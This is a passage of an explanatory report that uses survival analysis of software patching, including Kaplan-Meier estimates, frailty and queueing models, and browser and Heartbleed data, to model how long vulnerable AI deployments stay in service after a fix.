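# Survival analysis of software patching as a model for how long vulnerable AI deployments stay in service after a fix

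## What a fix, an exposure and a survival curve are

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as the death of a patient or the failure of a machine part. Security researchers have applied it to software patching for about two decades. After a vendor releases an update that removes a security flaw, copies of the old version keep running until somebody updates them. A survival curve shows the share of those copies that are still vulnerable over time. AI systems are also software, with familiar kinds of flaws in the programs around a model and other flaws in the model itself. Researchers have drawn many survival curves for browsers and web servers, but it is much less clear whether those curves can be used to estimate how long a flawed AI system stays in service after a fix.

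### The life of a vulnerability

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, identify five dates in the life of a vulnerability: when a programmer introduces the flaw, when somebody finds it, when it becomes public, when a fix becomes available, and when every affected machine has the fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier called this whole period the window of exposure. Real cases often skip a stage. If the finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor can publish the flaw and the fix on the same day, and a vendor that patches silently never discloses the flaw at all.

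Alexopoulos and colleagues measured the early part of this life in 11 open-source projects and found that about four years passed on average between the change that introduced a flaw and the change that removed it. This report is about the last interval, from the release of the fix until the last vulnerable copy has it. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015) followed ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers. They call this interval the deployment delay, to distinguish it from the time the vendor takes to produce a patch. The delay is dangerous because attackers can study a patch to work out what it repairs, then build an exploit against everyone who has not installed it.

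### How a fix reaches an AI deployment

A deployment here means one running copy of a model, a model server, an agent framework or an application that calls a model. A fix is the release that removes the flaw, whether a software patch, a new set of weights or a provider's replacement of a model it hosts. A fix can reach a deployment by four routes, which differ mainly in who has to act.

The software around a model includes model servers, which load a model and answer requests for it over a network (Ollama and vLLM are two common ones), and agent frameworks, which are libraries that let a model call tools and act on the results. Flaws in this software are fixed the same way as flaws in conventional software. The maintainers publish a new release, and whoever runs a copy must install it and restart the program. If a company has built the framework into its own product, its customers have to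 wait for the company to update it.

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file. When the developer of a downloadable model trains a weakness out of it, the result is a new file, which each operator has to download and load in place of the old one. The developer cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. An operator who has trained the old weights further on private data also has to repeat that training on the new weights.

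The provider of a hosted model can fix it without any action by the developers who use it. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 November 2026 the company updated the model behind the name chat-latest. Applications that call that name switched to the new model automatically. When a provider repairs a flaw this way, all deployments that use the name become safe at the same time, or within the few days that a gradual roll-out takes.

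Many developers prefer that the model not change without their knowledge, so they call it by a dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which always refers to the same version. Even after a better version is released, an application pinned this way keeps using the old model, with its flaws, until the developer edits the name, ideally after testing the replacement.

Providers eventually end this by retiring the old version, whereas an unsupported web server can run for as long as its hardware lasts. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, though it can move faster when safety or compliance requires it. It announced on 11 June 2026 that gpt-5-2025-08-07 would shut down on 11 December. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models,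 after which requests fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 61 days, from 30 September to 30 November 2026. But Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate on their clouds, and OpenAI sometimes provides dedicated capacity to a customer who wants to keep a model past its shutdown.

A setting can determine whether the provider or the developer has to move a deployment to a new model version. Microsoft's Foundry platform, which hosts models from several companies, lets customers choose for each deployment whether it stays on one version or updates automatically. According to Microsoft's guidance for government customers, when a version is retired, a deployment that has opted out of upgrades starts returning errors, while one set to upgrade at expiry moves to the next version automatically.

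### Reading a survival curve

Take all the deployments that are vulnerable on the day of the fix, and let $T$ be the number of days until a given one receives it. The survival function

$$S(t) = P(T > t)$$

is the share still vulnerable after $t$ days. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard is the rate at which the deployments that are still vulnerable at time $t$ receive the fix at that moment:

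$$h(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}$$

*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), written for cancer researchers, explains that the survival function and the hazard function determine each other. With a hazard of 0.023 per day, about 2.3% of the remaining copies receive the fix each day, however many remain. If the hazard stays constant, the survival curve is the exponential $S(t) = e^{-0.023t}$, which falls by the same fraction every month. Its half-life, the time at which $S(t)$ reaches one half, is about 30 days.

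Patching curves tend to start out like an exponential and then flatten. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) defines a heavy tail as one that decays more slowly than exponentially. This means that for any positive rate $\lambda$, $S(t)$ ends up far above $e^{-\lambda t}$. This is easier to test by writing the survival function as $S(t) = e^{-g(t)}$, where $g(t)$ is the hazard added up from day 0 to day $t$. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) counts the tail as heavy if $g$ grows more slowly than a straight line, which happens whenever the hazard falls towards zero. One reason the hazard can fall is that quick deployers leave the vulnerable group first.

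Early data barely distinguish a constant hazard from a falling one. Suppose 10,000 deployments have a half-life of 30 days. If the hazard is constant, 25% of them are still vulnerable after 60 days and about two deployments are after a year. If the hazard instead falls as $1/(30+t)$, with $t$ in days, the survival function is $30/(30+t)$ and the half-life is again 30 days. In that case, 33% are still vulnerable after 60 days and about 760 deployments are after a year.

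A heavy-tailed curve still gets to zero in the end. A plateau is a level below which the curve never falls, because some deployments never receive the fix at all. If their share is $\pi$, and $S_u(t)$ is the survival function of all the others, then

$$S(t) = \pi + (1 - \pi)\,S_u(t)$$

Medical statisticians use this formula for patients who will never relapse. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) think statisticians use it too freely. They simulated 5,000 subjects who would all eventually experience the event, with a hazard that rose and fell in waves. The curves flattened at around 55%, then at about 25% when the observation period was longer, and the standard statistical tests confirmed a plateau both times. Examinations at fixed intervals can also create a false plateau, because nothing seems to happen between visits. Quarterly server scans are likely to produce flat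 stretches for this reason alone.

### Ten servers

Observation ends while some servers are still vulnerable, and other servers drop out earlier because they change their network address or become hidden behind a firewall. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the researcher knows the server was vulnerable when last seen but not what happened to it afterward.

Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, worked out how to use this partial knowledge without assuming any shape for the curve. Their estimator is

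$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where the $t_i$ are the days on which at least one server receives the fix, $d_i$ is the number that receive it on that day, and $n_i$ is the number that were still vulnerable and under observation just before. Each factor is the estimated chance that a server which has stayed vulnerable so far gets through that day still vulnerable.

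In a hypothetical group of ten vulnerable servers, operators fix one on day 3, one on day 5, one on day 12 and one on day 40. Two can no longer be observed after day 20, and four are still vulnerable when observation ends on day 90.

| Day | Event | Vulnerable and in view just before | Factor | Estimated share still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | one fix | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | one fix | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
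| 12 | one fix | 8 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 20 | two lost | 7 | none | 0.70 |
| 40 | one fix | 5 | 4/5 | 0.56 |
| 90 | observation ends | 4 | none | 0.56 |

Up to day 12, the estimate is simply the share of servers still open. On day 20 the estimate doesn't change, because no server is fixed, but only five servers remain under observation. The fix on day 40 therefore removes a fifth of the remaining share, leaving 0.70 × 4/5 = 0.56. Adding up the servers gives the same result. Four are known to be open on day 90, and each of the two lost servers had an estimated 4/5 chance of staying open from day 20 to day 90, which adds 1.6 for a total of 5.6 out of ten.

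The average over the closed cases is (3 + 5 + 12 + 40) / 4 = 15 days. The best estimate is that more than half of the servers are still vulnerable after three months, but a manager who saw only the average would suppose that the problem was over within a few weeks. The half-life is longer than the observation period, so it can't be estimated more precisely than "probably more than 90 days". The average can also fall when patching gets worse. If the operator of the day-40 server had never patched it, the average over closed cases would drop to less than 7 days, while the share still vulnerable would rise to 70%. In *Remediation Half‑Life*, the security company Empirical Security criticizes mean time to remediate, a popular measure in corporate security, on these grounds and recommends the half-life instead.

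The area under the curve gives the exposure. Over the 90 days, each server is vulnerable for an estimated 58 days on average, so the ten servers accumulate 580 exposure-days, the number of vulnerable deployments summed over every day. Nearly half of these, 280, fall after day 40, when patching has stopped.

Dropping the lost servers from the data would have changed little in this case (four open out of eight, or 50%), but it can cause much larger errors. Kaplan and Meier describe a two-year test of 100 items, of which 30 survive the first year and 15 the second. A later batch of 1,000 items has time for only one year of testing, which 250 survive. Kaplan and Meier's method combines the batches. Of the 1,100 items, 280 (25.5%) survive the first year, and half of the 30 observed for a second year survive that too, so the two-year estimate is 12.7%. Dropping the 250 survivors with unfinished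 tests would give 15 out of 850, or less than 2%.

The 56% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten servers. *Actuarial Analysis of Survival after Breast Cancer Diagnosis among Lithuanian Females* states Greenwood's formula for the standard error, which here gives about 17 percentage points and a rough 95% range from 23% to 89%. That range is too narrow if one administrator looks after several of the servers, because the formula treats them as independent.

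The other doubt concerns the two servers that vanished. The estimator assumes that they were as likely to be patched later as the servers that stayed in view. Kaplan and Meier say this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny", and the data cannot test it, whatever the sample size. If the operators read about the flaw and hid the servers behind a firewall, they probably also patched them by day 90, and 56% is too high. If a hosting company moved its cheapest and least maintained machines to new addresses, 56% is too low.

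### Clock, unit and event

Two studies of the same patching can report very different half-lives because they measure differently, for example by starting the clock on different days. If a flaw becomes public 30 days before its fix, a half-life of 20 days from the fix is 50 days from disclosure. Nappa and colleagues count from the first day that a patched version appears on any computer in their data, since the public vulnerability databases do not record when patches came out. Empirical Security describes its half-life as the time until a firm has dealt with half of the vulnerabilities open today. Those include vulnerabilities from earlier months that remained open after the easier ones were fixed, so a half-life measured from today will tend to be longer than one measured from a patch release.

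The starting date also determines which deployments belong to the population. Somebody who installs an old release three weeks after the fix adds a vulnerable deployment that did not exist on day 0. A single internet scan counts it along with the others. Such a scan measures prevalence, the vulnerable share of the deployments it finds, and prevalence can stay level while every original deployment receives the fix.

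A survival curve also depends on what it counts. Suppose one company runs 900 model servers and patches them all on the first day, while 100 hobbyists run one server each and do nothing. Then 10% of the machines are still vulnerable, but 99% of the operators are. Nappa and colleagues count computers and draw one curve for each cluster of vulnerabilities that the same new version repairs, which reduces 1,593 vulnerabilities to 408 curves. Empirical Security gets its half-life of 159 days by pooling more than three billion findings from over 500 firms. A finding is one vulnerability on one system, so a machine with twenty flaws is counted twenty times, and a firm with a huge network can outweigh many small ones. Neither approach measures how long a typical organisation takes to patch a typical flaw.

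Nappa and colleagues count a computer as fixed once a patched version is installed, even if the patch has not taken effect because the user has not restarted the program. In some analyses they also count a move to any other version without the flaw, including one that predates it. The survival curve includes only the first fix on each computer, so it cannot rise again. In practice, computers do become vulnerable again, for instance when a printer driver installs an old copy of Adobe Reader. Their data also do not record when the program is removed, so a computer without it may still count as vulnerable.

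A deployment that its owner switches off is neither fixed nor vulnerable. If the two servers that vanished on day 20 were switched off, then by day 90 operators have fixed four of the ten, two are gone and four are still vulnerable, a share of 40%. The 56% figure estimates the share that would still be vulnerable if nobody ever switched a server off. Putter and Andersen object to the same practice in medicine, where researchers studying relapse treat patients who die in remission as if they had merely dropped out of the study. They recommend estimating the probability of each outcome side by side. This matters a lot for pinned versions of hosted models, because on the retirement date every deployment that still calls the old version leaves the vulnerable population at once, without a fix.

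## Theory: why some deployments stay unpatched for years

The simplest model of patching assumes a constant hazard. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), a set of simple models of attack and defence, assumes this, with half of patches in place after about 100 days. At that rate, 8% of systems are still vulnerable after one year and 0.6% after two. If the curve flattens instead, something must be lowering the hazard. Operators may keep postponing patches for more urgent work, those who patch quickly may leave the vulnerable group first, or some deployments may be impossible to fix. These explanations can all be true at once, and they produce such similar curves that a good fit is only weak evidence for any one of them.

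### A task at the bottom of the list

*Effects of Diversity and Procrastination in Priority Queuing Theory* (Saichev and Sornette, 2009) starts from the observation that people dislike interrupting their work or games to install an update and restart the computer. In its model, a person already has a backlog of tasks when the fix is released, and new tasks keep arriving. The update has the lowest priority, so the person installs it only when every other task is done.

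The backlog moves up and down like a random walk, and the update happens when it first reaches zero. Whether the backlog tends to grow or shrink depends on the time deficit, the average time a task takes minus the average time between new tasks. Saichev and Sornette use a scaled version, $\beta$, which also accounts for the size of the starting backlog and how irregular the work is.

If $\beta$ is negative, the person has time to spare and will eventually install the update. The survival curve then ends in an exponential decline. If $\beta$ is positive, work arrives faster than the person can do it, and the backlog may never reach zero. The probability that the person never installs the update is

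$$S(\infty) = 1 - e^{-4\beta}$$

which is the height of the plateau. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, the backlog has no tendency in either direction, and the formula of Saichev and Sornette reduces to

$$S = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right) \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the time since the fix, in units that depend on the starting backlog, and erf is the error function, which gives probabilities for the normal distribution. The approximation holds for large $\rho$. This is a power law with exponent 1/2, meaning that the share still vulnerable halves each time the elapsed time quadruples. Some papers give the exponent as 3/2 because they describe the probability density of the waiting time, which falls one power faster than the survival function. If $\beta$ is close to zero but not equal to it, the power law holds until $\rho$ reaches about $1/\beta^2$,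 after which the exponential or the plateau takes over.

Small changes in workload have large effects in this model. Suppose everyone starts with a backlog of ten average tasks, new tasks arrive at random, and half of the people install the update within 45 days when work arrives exactly as fast as they can do it. With work balanced in this way, 19% are still vulnerable after a year. That share falls to 4.5% if the flow of work is 5% below what they can handle, and rises to 42% if it is 5% above. In the last case, 39% of people never install the update.

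The power law therefore holds only if people are close to balance. Saichev and Sornette conjecture that they are, because people with spare time find new things to do and people with too much work start ignoring some of it. This is plausible for people who patch their own computers, but less convincing for a company that employs administrators to install patches, since patching is then part of their job and not their lowest priority.

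Saichev and Sornette also consider people who put off the update even when they are free. If new work arrives before they start the update, they have to wait until they are free again. The curve still ends up with the same exponent, but it declines much more slowly at first. When work is in balance, the length of this slow phase grows with the square of the average procrastination time, so procrastinating ten times as long makes it about a hundred times longer.

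### Browser updates in Google's logs

*Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics* (Maillart, Sornette and colleagues, 2010) compared this theory with data on how quickly people abandoned old versions of Firefox, Safari, Opera and Chrome. Browsers normally send their version number to the websites they contact. Google calculated the share of users on each version from logs collected between December 2006 and April 2009, with a gap of a few months in 2008. It used cookies to avoid counting the same browser twice in a day.

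Maillart and colleagues let the time deficit $\beta$ vary across users according to a normal distribution, then fitted its mean and standard deviation to the decline of each of 44 versions. The results covered all the regimes of the theory. Firefox 3.0.3 followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.5, and the fitted users were nearly all at $\beta = 0$. The decline of Firefox 1.5.0.8 was essentially exponential. Firefox 1.5.0.11 fell with an exponent of about 0.9 and Safari 2 with an exponent of only about 0.3, and both then showed signs of a plateau.

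The theory can fit many different curves, but the fits are not a strong test of it. A model that has two adjustable parameters for each curve and can produce an exponential, a power law or a plateau would be hard to refute with data of this kind. The two versions of Firefox 1.5 are also hard for the theory to explain. If the time deficit depends mainly on how busy people are, its distribution among users of one browser should be similar from one minor update to the next, but the fit for 1.5.0.8 needs a narrow distribution and the fit for 1.5.0.11 a very broad one. Maillart and colleagues suggest that complications may have kept some users from installing the update easily. That is reasonable, but it means the shape of the curve depends on the update as well as on users' spare time.

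The data are daily shares, so they do not show whether the same people were late each time. The fitted model already includes differences between users, so its success cannot show that queues matter more than those differences.

### Quick and slow deployers

The hazard of a population can fall even if each member's hazard stays constant. In 1963 Proschan, a statistician at Boeing, was trying to explain why air-conditioning systems seemed to fail less often as they got older. He had pooled data from systems with different failure rates. Those with high rates failed early, so the systems still running later were increasingly the reliable ones. He used a theorem that the hazard of a mixture of exponential distributions never rises, and suggested that the same effect might explain falling rates in other fields.

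*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1983) illustrates the effect with two groups. The first makes up 60% of the population and has a constant hazard of 0.06, while the other 40% have a constant hazard of 0.01. The population's hazard starts at 0.04 and is below 0.012 by time 75, when nearly everyone left belongs to the second group. One of the paper's applications is to former prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. Each person's risk may be constant, and the rate may decline because those at high risk reoffend sooner. The paper also shows that a population's hazard can fall for a while even though it is rising for every individual. Reminders could therefore be making each operator more likely to patch with each passing month while the patching rate among the remaining unpatched deployments still falls.

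With many groups, it is easier to give each deployer a multiplier $z$ on the average hazard $\lambda$. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, called this hidden multiplier frailty. In their subject a frail person dies early, so in patching, confusingly, the "frail" deployers are the ones who install fixes quickly. A deployer with frailty $z$ is still vulnerable after $t$ days with probability $e^{-z\lambda t}$. Suppose that $z$ has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance $\theta$. Writing $k = 1/\theta$, its density is

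$$f(z) = \frac{k^k}{\Gamma(k)}\, z^{k-1} e^{-kz}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The survival function of the population is the average over all deployers:

$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-z\lambda t} f(z)\,dz = \frac{k^k}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^\infty z^{k-1} e^{-(k+\lambda t)z}\,dz = \left(\frac{k}{k+\lambda t}\right)^k$$

Putting $\theta$ back in gives

$$S(t) = (1+\theta\lambda t)^{-1/\theta}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{\lambda}{1+\theta\lambda t}$$

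As $\theta$ approaches zero, the deployers become identical and the curve becomes exponential. For any $\theta$ above zero, the hazard falls towards zero over time and the tail is a power law with exponent $1/\theta$. The curve $30/(30+t)$, used earlier to illustrate a falling hazard, has $\theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1/30$ per day.

With $\theta = 2$ the exponent is 1/2, the same as for the queue in exact balance. This requires large differences between deployers. About a quarter have a hazard below a tenth of the average, and 8% have a hazard below a hundredth of it. If the average hazard is 1/30 per day, the slowest 8% have half-lives of more than five and a half years.

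The gamma distribution is popular because it gives the integral a simple answer, and there is no deeper reason for choosing it. The number of deployers with a hazard close to zero determines the tail, but early data contain little information about these deployers because few of them have patched yet.

### Deployments that nobody ever fixes

If a device cannot run the new version, or its owner has forgotten that it exists, its hazard of being patched may be zero. When a population includes some deployments like this, its survival curve levels off above zero, and its overall hazard falls as the fixable ones are patched. In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 5% of a population is immune and everyone else has a steadily rising hazard. The population's hazard rises at first and then falls, even though no individual's hazard goes down.

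A queue can produce a plateau even when every deployment can be fixed. In an overloaded group, everyone has some chance of reaching the update, and those who never do are the ones whose backlog happened to grow at the start. A plateau can also appear when the group isn't overloaded on average. If the time deficits are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, Saichev and Sornette's formula gives a plateau of 13%, because half of the people have more work than they can finish.

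Putter and Andersen's false plateaus show how hard it is to distinguish a hazard of zero from a very small one. The difference hardly matters for a six-month forecast, but it can matter a lot over five years. For the longer forecast, it is better to look for physical reasons why a deployment can't be patched than to rely on the shape of the curve.

### Five curves with the same median

When researchers want a formula with a falling hazard and have no particular mechanism in mind, they often use the Weibull distribution:

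$$S(t) = e^{-(t/b)^k}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{b}\left(\frac{t}{b}\right)^{k-1}$$

Here $b$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets the shape. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$. When $k < 1$, it falls over time and the tail is heavy, though lighter than a power law's.

Many published Weibull fits in security describe stages in the life of a vulnerability other than the time deployers take to install a fix. Lidestri and Rowe (2022), in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, studied 3,161 operating-system vulnerabilities whose patches came out after the flaw was public. They found a shape of 0.70 for the time vendors took to release the patch. This was the best fit they tried, but it gives a median of 25 days, and the actual median was 18. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) reports shapes of 0.51 to 0.61 for the time until attackers exploit a vulnerability.

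The table compares a Weibull curve of shape 0.5 with four others. All have a median of 45 days.

| Curve | Still vulnerable after 7 days | 90 days | 1 year | 5 years | Mean time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 90% | 25% | 0.4% | almost 0 | 65 days |
| Weibull, shape 0.5 | 76% | 38% | 14% | 1% | 187 days |
| Gamma frailty, $\theta = 2$ | 83% | 38% | 20% | 9% | infinite |
| Queue in exact balance | 91% | 37% | 19% | 8% | infinite |
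| 20% never fixed, others exponential | 89% | 31% | 20% | 20% | infinite |

The median is the same for all five because it depends only on when the faster half of the deployers finish. Someone who knows only the median could therefore be wrong about the one-year figure by a factor of fifty. An observation at 90 days would rule out the exponential but would hardly help to choose between the Weibull, frailty and queue models, which are within about one percentage point of each other on that day. After five years, the Weibull curve is far below the other two.

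The mean time to fix is the area under the survival curve. Under the exponential model, that area barely grows after about a year. Under gamma frailty with $\theta = 2$, the average deployment is vulnerable for 121 days of the first year, 302 days of the first five years and 439 days of the first ten. This average grows without limit because the few deployments still vulnerable are fixed so slowly that each extra year adds a substantial amount. The same happens whenever the tail is a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, which for gamma frailty means $\theta \geq 1$. When the queue is in balance, the mean is also infinite, even though each person is certain to install the update eventually.

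In practice every deployment eventually shuts down, so the real mean is finite. But it depends mostly on when deployments shut down, which makes it a poor measure of how people patch. An average calculated from data with a tail like this would also depend on how long the study lasted.

Some evidence points to a milder tail. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reports decay exponents between 2 and 3 for the time that vulnerabilities remain open. If these exponents describe the probability density, the survival function has an exponent between 1 and 2, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The paper proves that when patching times are heavy-tailed, the number of open vulnerabilities has a long memory even if new ones arrive completely at random, so a month with unusually many new vulnerabilities can still affect the number years later.

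Statistical tests of fit do not settle how heavy the tail is. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) compared four distributions for how long vulnerabilities lasted in Maven, a repository of Java libraries. The test rejected the Weibull but accepted both the gamma and the log-normal. The gamma, which here describes the times themselves rather than differences in frailty, fit better for libraries far down a chain of dependencies. A gamma distribution eventually declines like an exponential, while a log-normal has a heavy tail, so the two make very different predictions about the last few vulnerabilities.

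### Telling the explanations apart

Procrastination and mixing can produce exactly the same curve. For strong procrastination with work in balance, the result of Saichev and Sornette can be written as

$$S(y) = e^{y}\operatorname{erfc}(\sqrt{y}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-ry}\,\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{r}\,(1+r)}\,dr$$

where $y$ is time in suitable units and erfc is 1 minus erf. The left side describes identical people who keep putting off the update. The right side is an average of exponentials, which describes people who never procrastinate in this sense but have different constant hazards $r$. Since the two sides are equal, no amount of data on a single curve could show which description is right.

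There is one exception, at the start of the curve. In a queue without procrastination, few people patch in the first days because they have a backlog to clear, so the hazard rises at first. A mixture of constant hazards can never have a rising hazard, so a rise during the first week would rule out pure mixing. It would not be good evidence for a queue, however, because administrators who test every patch for a week would cause the same rise.

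*Patching, Fast and Slow*, which summarizes the security research firm Cyentia's work on corporate networks, reports that firms close half of their vulnerabilities in the first month and that 16% stay open for more than a year. Four models with a median of 30 days come close to the one-year figure: gamma frailty with $\theta = 2$ gives 16%, the balanced queue gives 15%, and a Weibull with a shape of about 0.39 and an exponential with a plateau at 16% both give 16%.

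Cyentia also found direct evidence of mixing, since some organisations patch very quickly and others very slowly. Patching speed also depends on the kind of device, and the half-life of vulnerabilities is ten times as long on network appliances as on Microsoft systems. But differences between kinds of device explain only part of the tail. About 15% of vulnerabilities on Microsoft systems are still open after a year, whereas a constant hazard with their 36-day half-life would leave about 0.1%. Among Microsoft systems, firms patch new versions of Windows quickly, while unsupported versions stay vulnerable for a long time. There is also a hint of queueing in Cyentia's data. Large organisations leave vulnerabilities without known exploits open for hundreds of days, and Cyentia suspects this is because they fix more dangerous ones first.

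Vaupel and Yashin warn that mistaking a population's hazard for an individual's can lead to bad policy, and the choice of remedy for slow patching is an example. In the table's gamma frailty curve, 20% of deployments are still vulnerable after a year. If someone could identify the slowest quarter of deployers and update their systems on the first day, about 2% would still be vulnerable after a year, compared with 15% if the quarter were chosen at random. If all deployers are identical and the tail comes from a queue, there is no slow quarter to find, and it would be more useful to make the update quicker to install or give it a higher priority, since a little spare time reduces the tail so much.

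Mixing can also make a successful policy look like a failure. Suppose a campaign permanently doubles every deployer's hazard. Under the same frailty curve, the share still vulnerable after a year falls from 20% to 14%. But the remaining group's hazard is by then only 2% higher than it would have been without the campaign, because more of the quick deployers have already left. An analyst who compared only the monthly patching rates might conclude that the effect had worn off.

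Researchers need to observe the same deployers over several fixes to distinguish lasting differences from bad luck. If a deployer has the same frailty $z$ each time, the probability of still being vulnerable $t$ days after each of two fixes is the average of $e^{-2z\lambda t}$, or $(1+2\theta\lambda t)^{-1/\theta}$. With the numbers in the table, 71% of the deployers who take more than a year to apply one fix would also take more than a year to apply the next. If all deployers are identical and start with a fresh backlog each time, the figure is about 19%, the same as for every other deployer. The fixes should be far apart, or one long backlog could delay both.

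Suitable data exist for ordinary software. *Patch Me If You Can* (Sarabi, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 400,000 Windows machines and four applications, and separated the influence of users from that of vendors. It found that users' promptness mattered less to a machine's security than how often new vulnerabilities appeared and how fast vendors released patches. This result concerns how often machines are vulnerable, so it does not show which mechanism causes the long tail.

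Repeated observation would still not fully separate lasting differences between teams from the effects of queues, because a team that is always short of staff will always have a queue and be late every time. Records of the reasons for each delay would help. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) analysed 132 delayed tasks from eight healthcare teams over more than four years and traced the delays to technology, people and organisation. With similar records, a researcher could check whether a given team is slower in busy months.

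The formulas also assume that deployers act independently. Maillart and colleagues chose browser updates because users receive the notice at about the same time and word of mouth and other social influences are almost absent. They left out Internet Explorer, partly because they could not identify all its minor updates, and partly because large organisations with their own update policies used it and could have biased the results. Many AI deployments are closer to this excluded case. When one company runs hundreds of model servers, a single decision can update all of them, so the servers share one frailty.

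## Observed patching of ordinary software

Published half-lives for ordinary software range from less than two days to more than a year. Part of this spread is real, since vulnerable copies usually disappear faster when programs update themselves than when someone has to act. The rest comes from differences in what researchers counted, when they started timing and how they treated cases still unpatched when observation ended.

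### Ten programs on 8.4 million computers

Nappa and colleagues used data from Symantec, whose consumer antivirus programs reported new executable files on the computers of customers who had opted in. They used these reports to determine when a computer moved from a vulnerable version of a program to a patched one between 2008 and 2012. They estimated survival curves with the Kaplan-Meier method and treated a computer as censored once it stopped reporting, for instance because its owner had removed the antivirus program or upgraded the operating system. People who had just upgraded Windows were probably also quicker than average to update other programs, so this censoring may make patching look slower than it was.

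Across all ten programs, the median time to patch half of the vulnerable computers was 45 days. The table gives the median times for each program, counting only the clusters of vulnerabilities that reached the milestone before the study ended. The percentages in brackets are the share of each program's clusters that did so.

| Program | Versions with automatic updates | Days until 50% had the fix | Days until 90% had the fix |
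|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 100% | 15 (100%) | 246 (93%) |
| Thunderbird | 3% | 27 (94%) | 129 (35%) |
| Firefox | 3% | 36 (91%) | 179 (39%) |
| Word | 37% | 79 (100%) | 799 (50%) |
| Safari | 0% | 123 (100%) | 651 (23%) |
| Adobe Reader | 12% | 188 (90%) | 219 (13%) |
| Opera | 33% | 228 (100%) | never |
| Flash Player | 15% | 247 (59%) | 689 (5%) |
| Quicktime | 0% | 268 (93%) | 997 (7%) |
| Wireshark | 0% | never | never |

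Chrome was the only program to reach 90% for more than half of its clusters. Only 13% of Reader's clusters reached that level, so its shorter time of 219 days, against Chrome's 246, does not show that Reader was patched faster.

The overall median of 45 days has a similar problem. It appears to cover only the 78% of clusters that reached the halfway mark at all. Nappa and colleagues report that 29% of clusters reached that mark within 30 days and 54% within 100 days, so if 45 days were the median for all clusters, only about 4% could have reached it between day 45 and day 100. The median for all clusters is probably 80 or 90 days. The overall figure also counts each cluster once, whether it affects a thousand computers or a million, and the three fastest-patched programs supply more than half of the clusters. Weighting each cluster by its program's typical number of vulnerable computers gives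 a midpoint of 79 days, which is Word's figure.

Chrome's figures allow a rough check on the theory. With a constant hazard and a half-life of 15 days, 90% of computers would have the fix after 50 days and 95% after 65, but Nappa and colleagues found 246 and 447 days. A Weibull curve through Chrome's 50% and 90% points has a shape of about 0.43 and predicts 454 days for the 95% point, very close to the observed 447. A gamma frailty curve through the same two points predicts about 700 days. This only weakly favours the Weibull, because the 447-day figure probably leaves out clusters that never reached 95%.

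An earlier study by Dübendorfer and Frei, based on the version numbers that browsers send to Google's web servers, found that 97% of active copies of Chrome, which updates automatically, had a new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and the long tail described above to copies that people install and then hardly ever open. Such copies rarely appear in web logs but do appear in an inventory of the files on a computer, so the two results can both be correct. Unused copies are still a risk, since Nappa and colleagues demonstrated two attacks that exploit old versions left on a computer.

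Firefox, Flash and Reader all switched to silent updates during the study. The median time to the halfway mark was 97 days for Reader versions with manual updates and 62 days for those with silent updates. The corresponding times were 158 and 107 days for Flash, and 26 and 20 days for Firefox. Two problems weaken this evidence for automation. Firefox introduced silent updates in August 2012, only four months before the data end, so any slow silent update had no time to reach the halfway mark and be counted in the median. For Reader, the median for all users was 188 days, longer than for either group. This would be impossible if the two groups made up the whole, so the comparison must rest on a subset of the computers.

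People also differed in how quickly they updated the same program. Nappa and colleagues identified 369 security analysts and about 33,000 software developers by the tools on their computers. Half of the analysts' vulnerable computers had the fix after 18 days, compared with 24 days for the developers'. This is consistent with a mixture of quick and slow deployers.

For an attacker, the early part of the survival curve can matter as much as the tail. Nappa and colleagues looked up when the first known exploit appeared for 54 of the vulnerabilities. On that date, a median of 86% of the vulnerable computers still lacked the fix. The true share is probably higher, because exploits tend to exist for a while before anyone records them.

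### Heartbleed and the Debian keys

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and the server's private key. The OpenSSL project disclosed the flaw and released the fix on 7 April 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues repeatedly scanned the million most popular websites for *The Matter of Heartbleed*. Of the sites that offered encrypted connections, 11.5% were vulnerable on 9 April and 3.1% on 4 June. Most of the decline came in the first two weeks. The share fell only a little between 26 April and 4 June, even though the researchers began notifying the operators of vulnerable servers about three weeks after the announcement.

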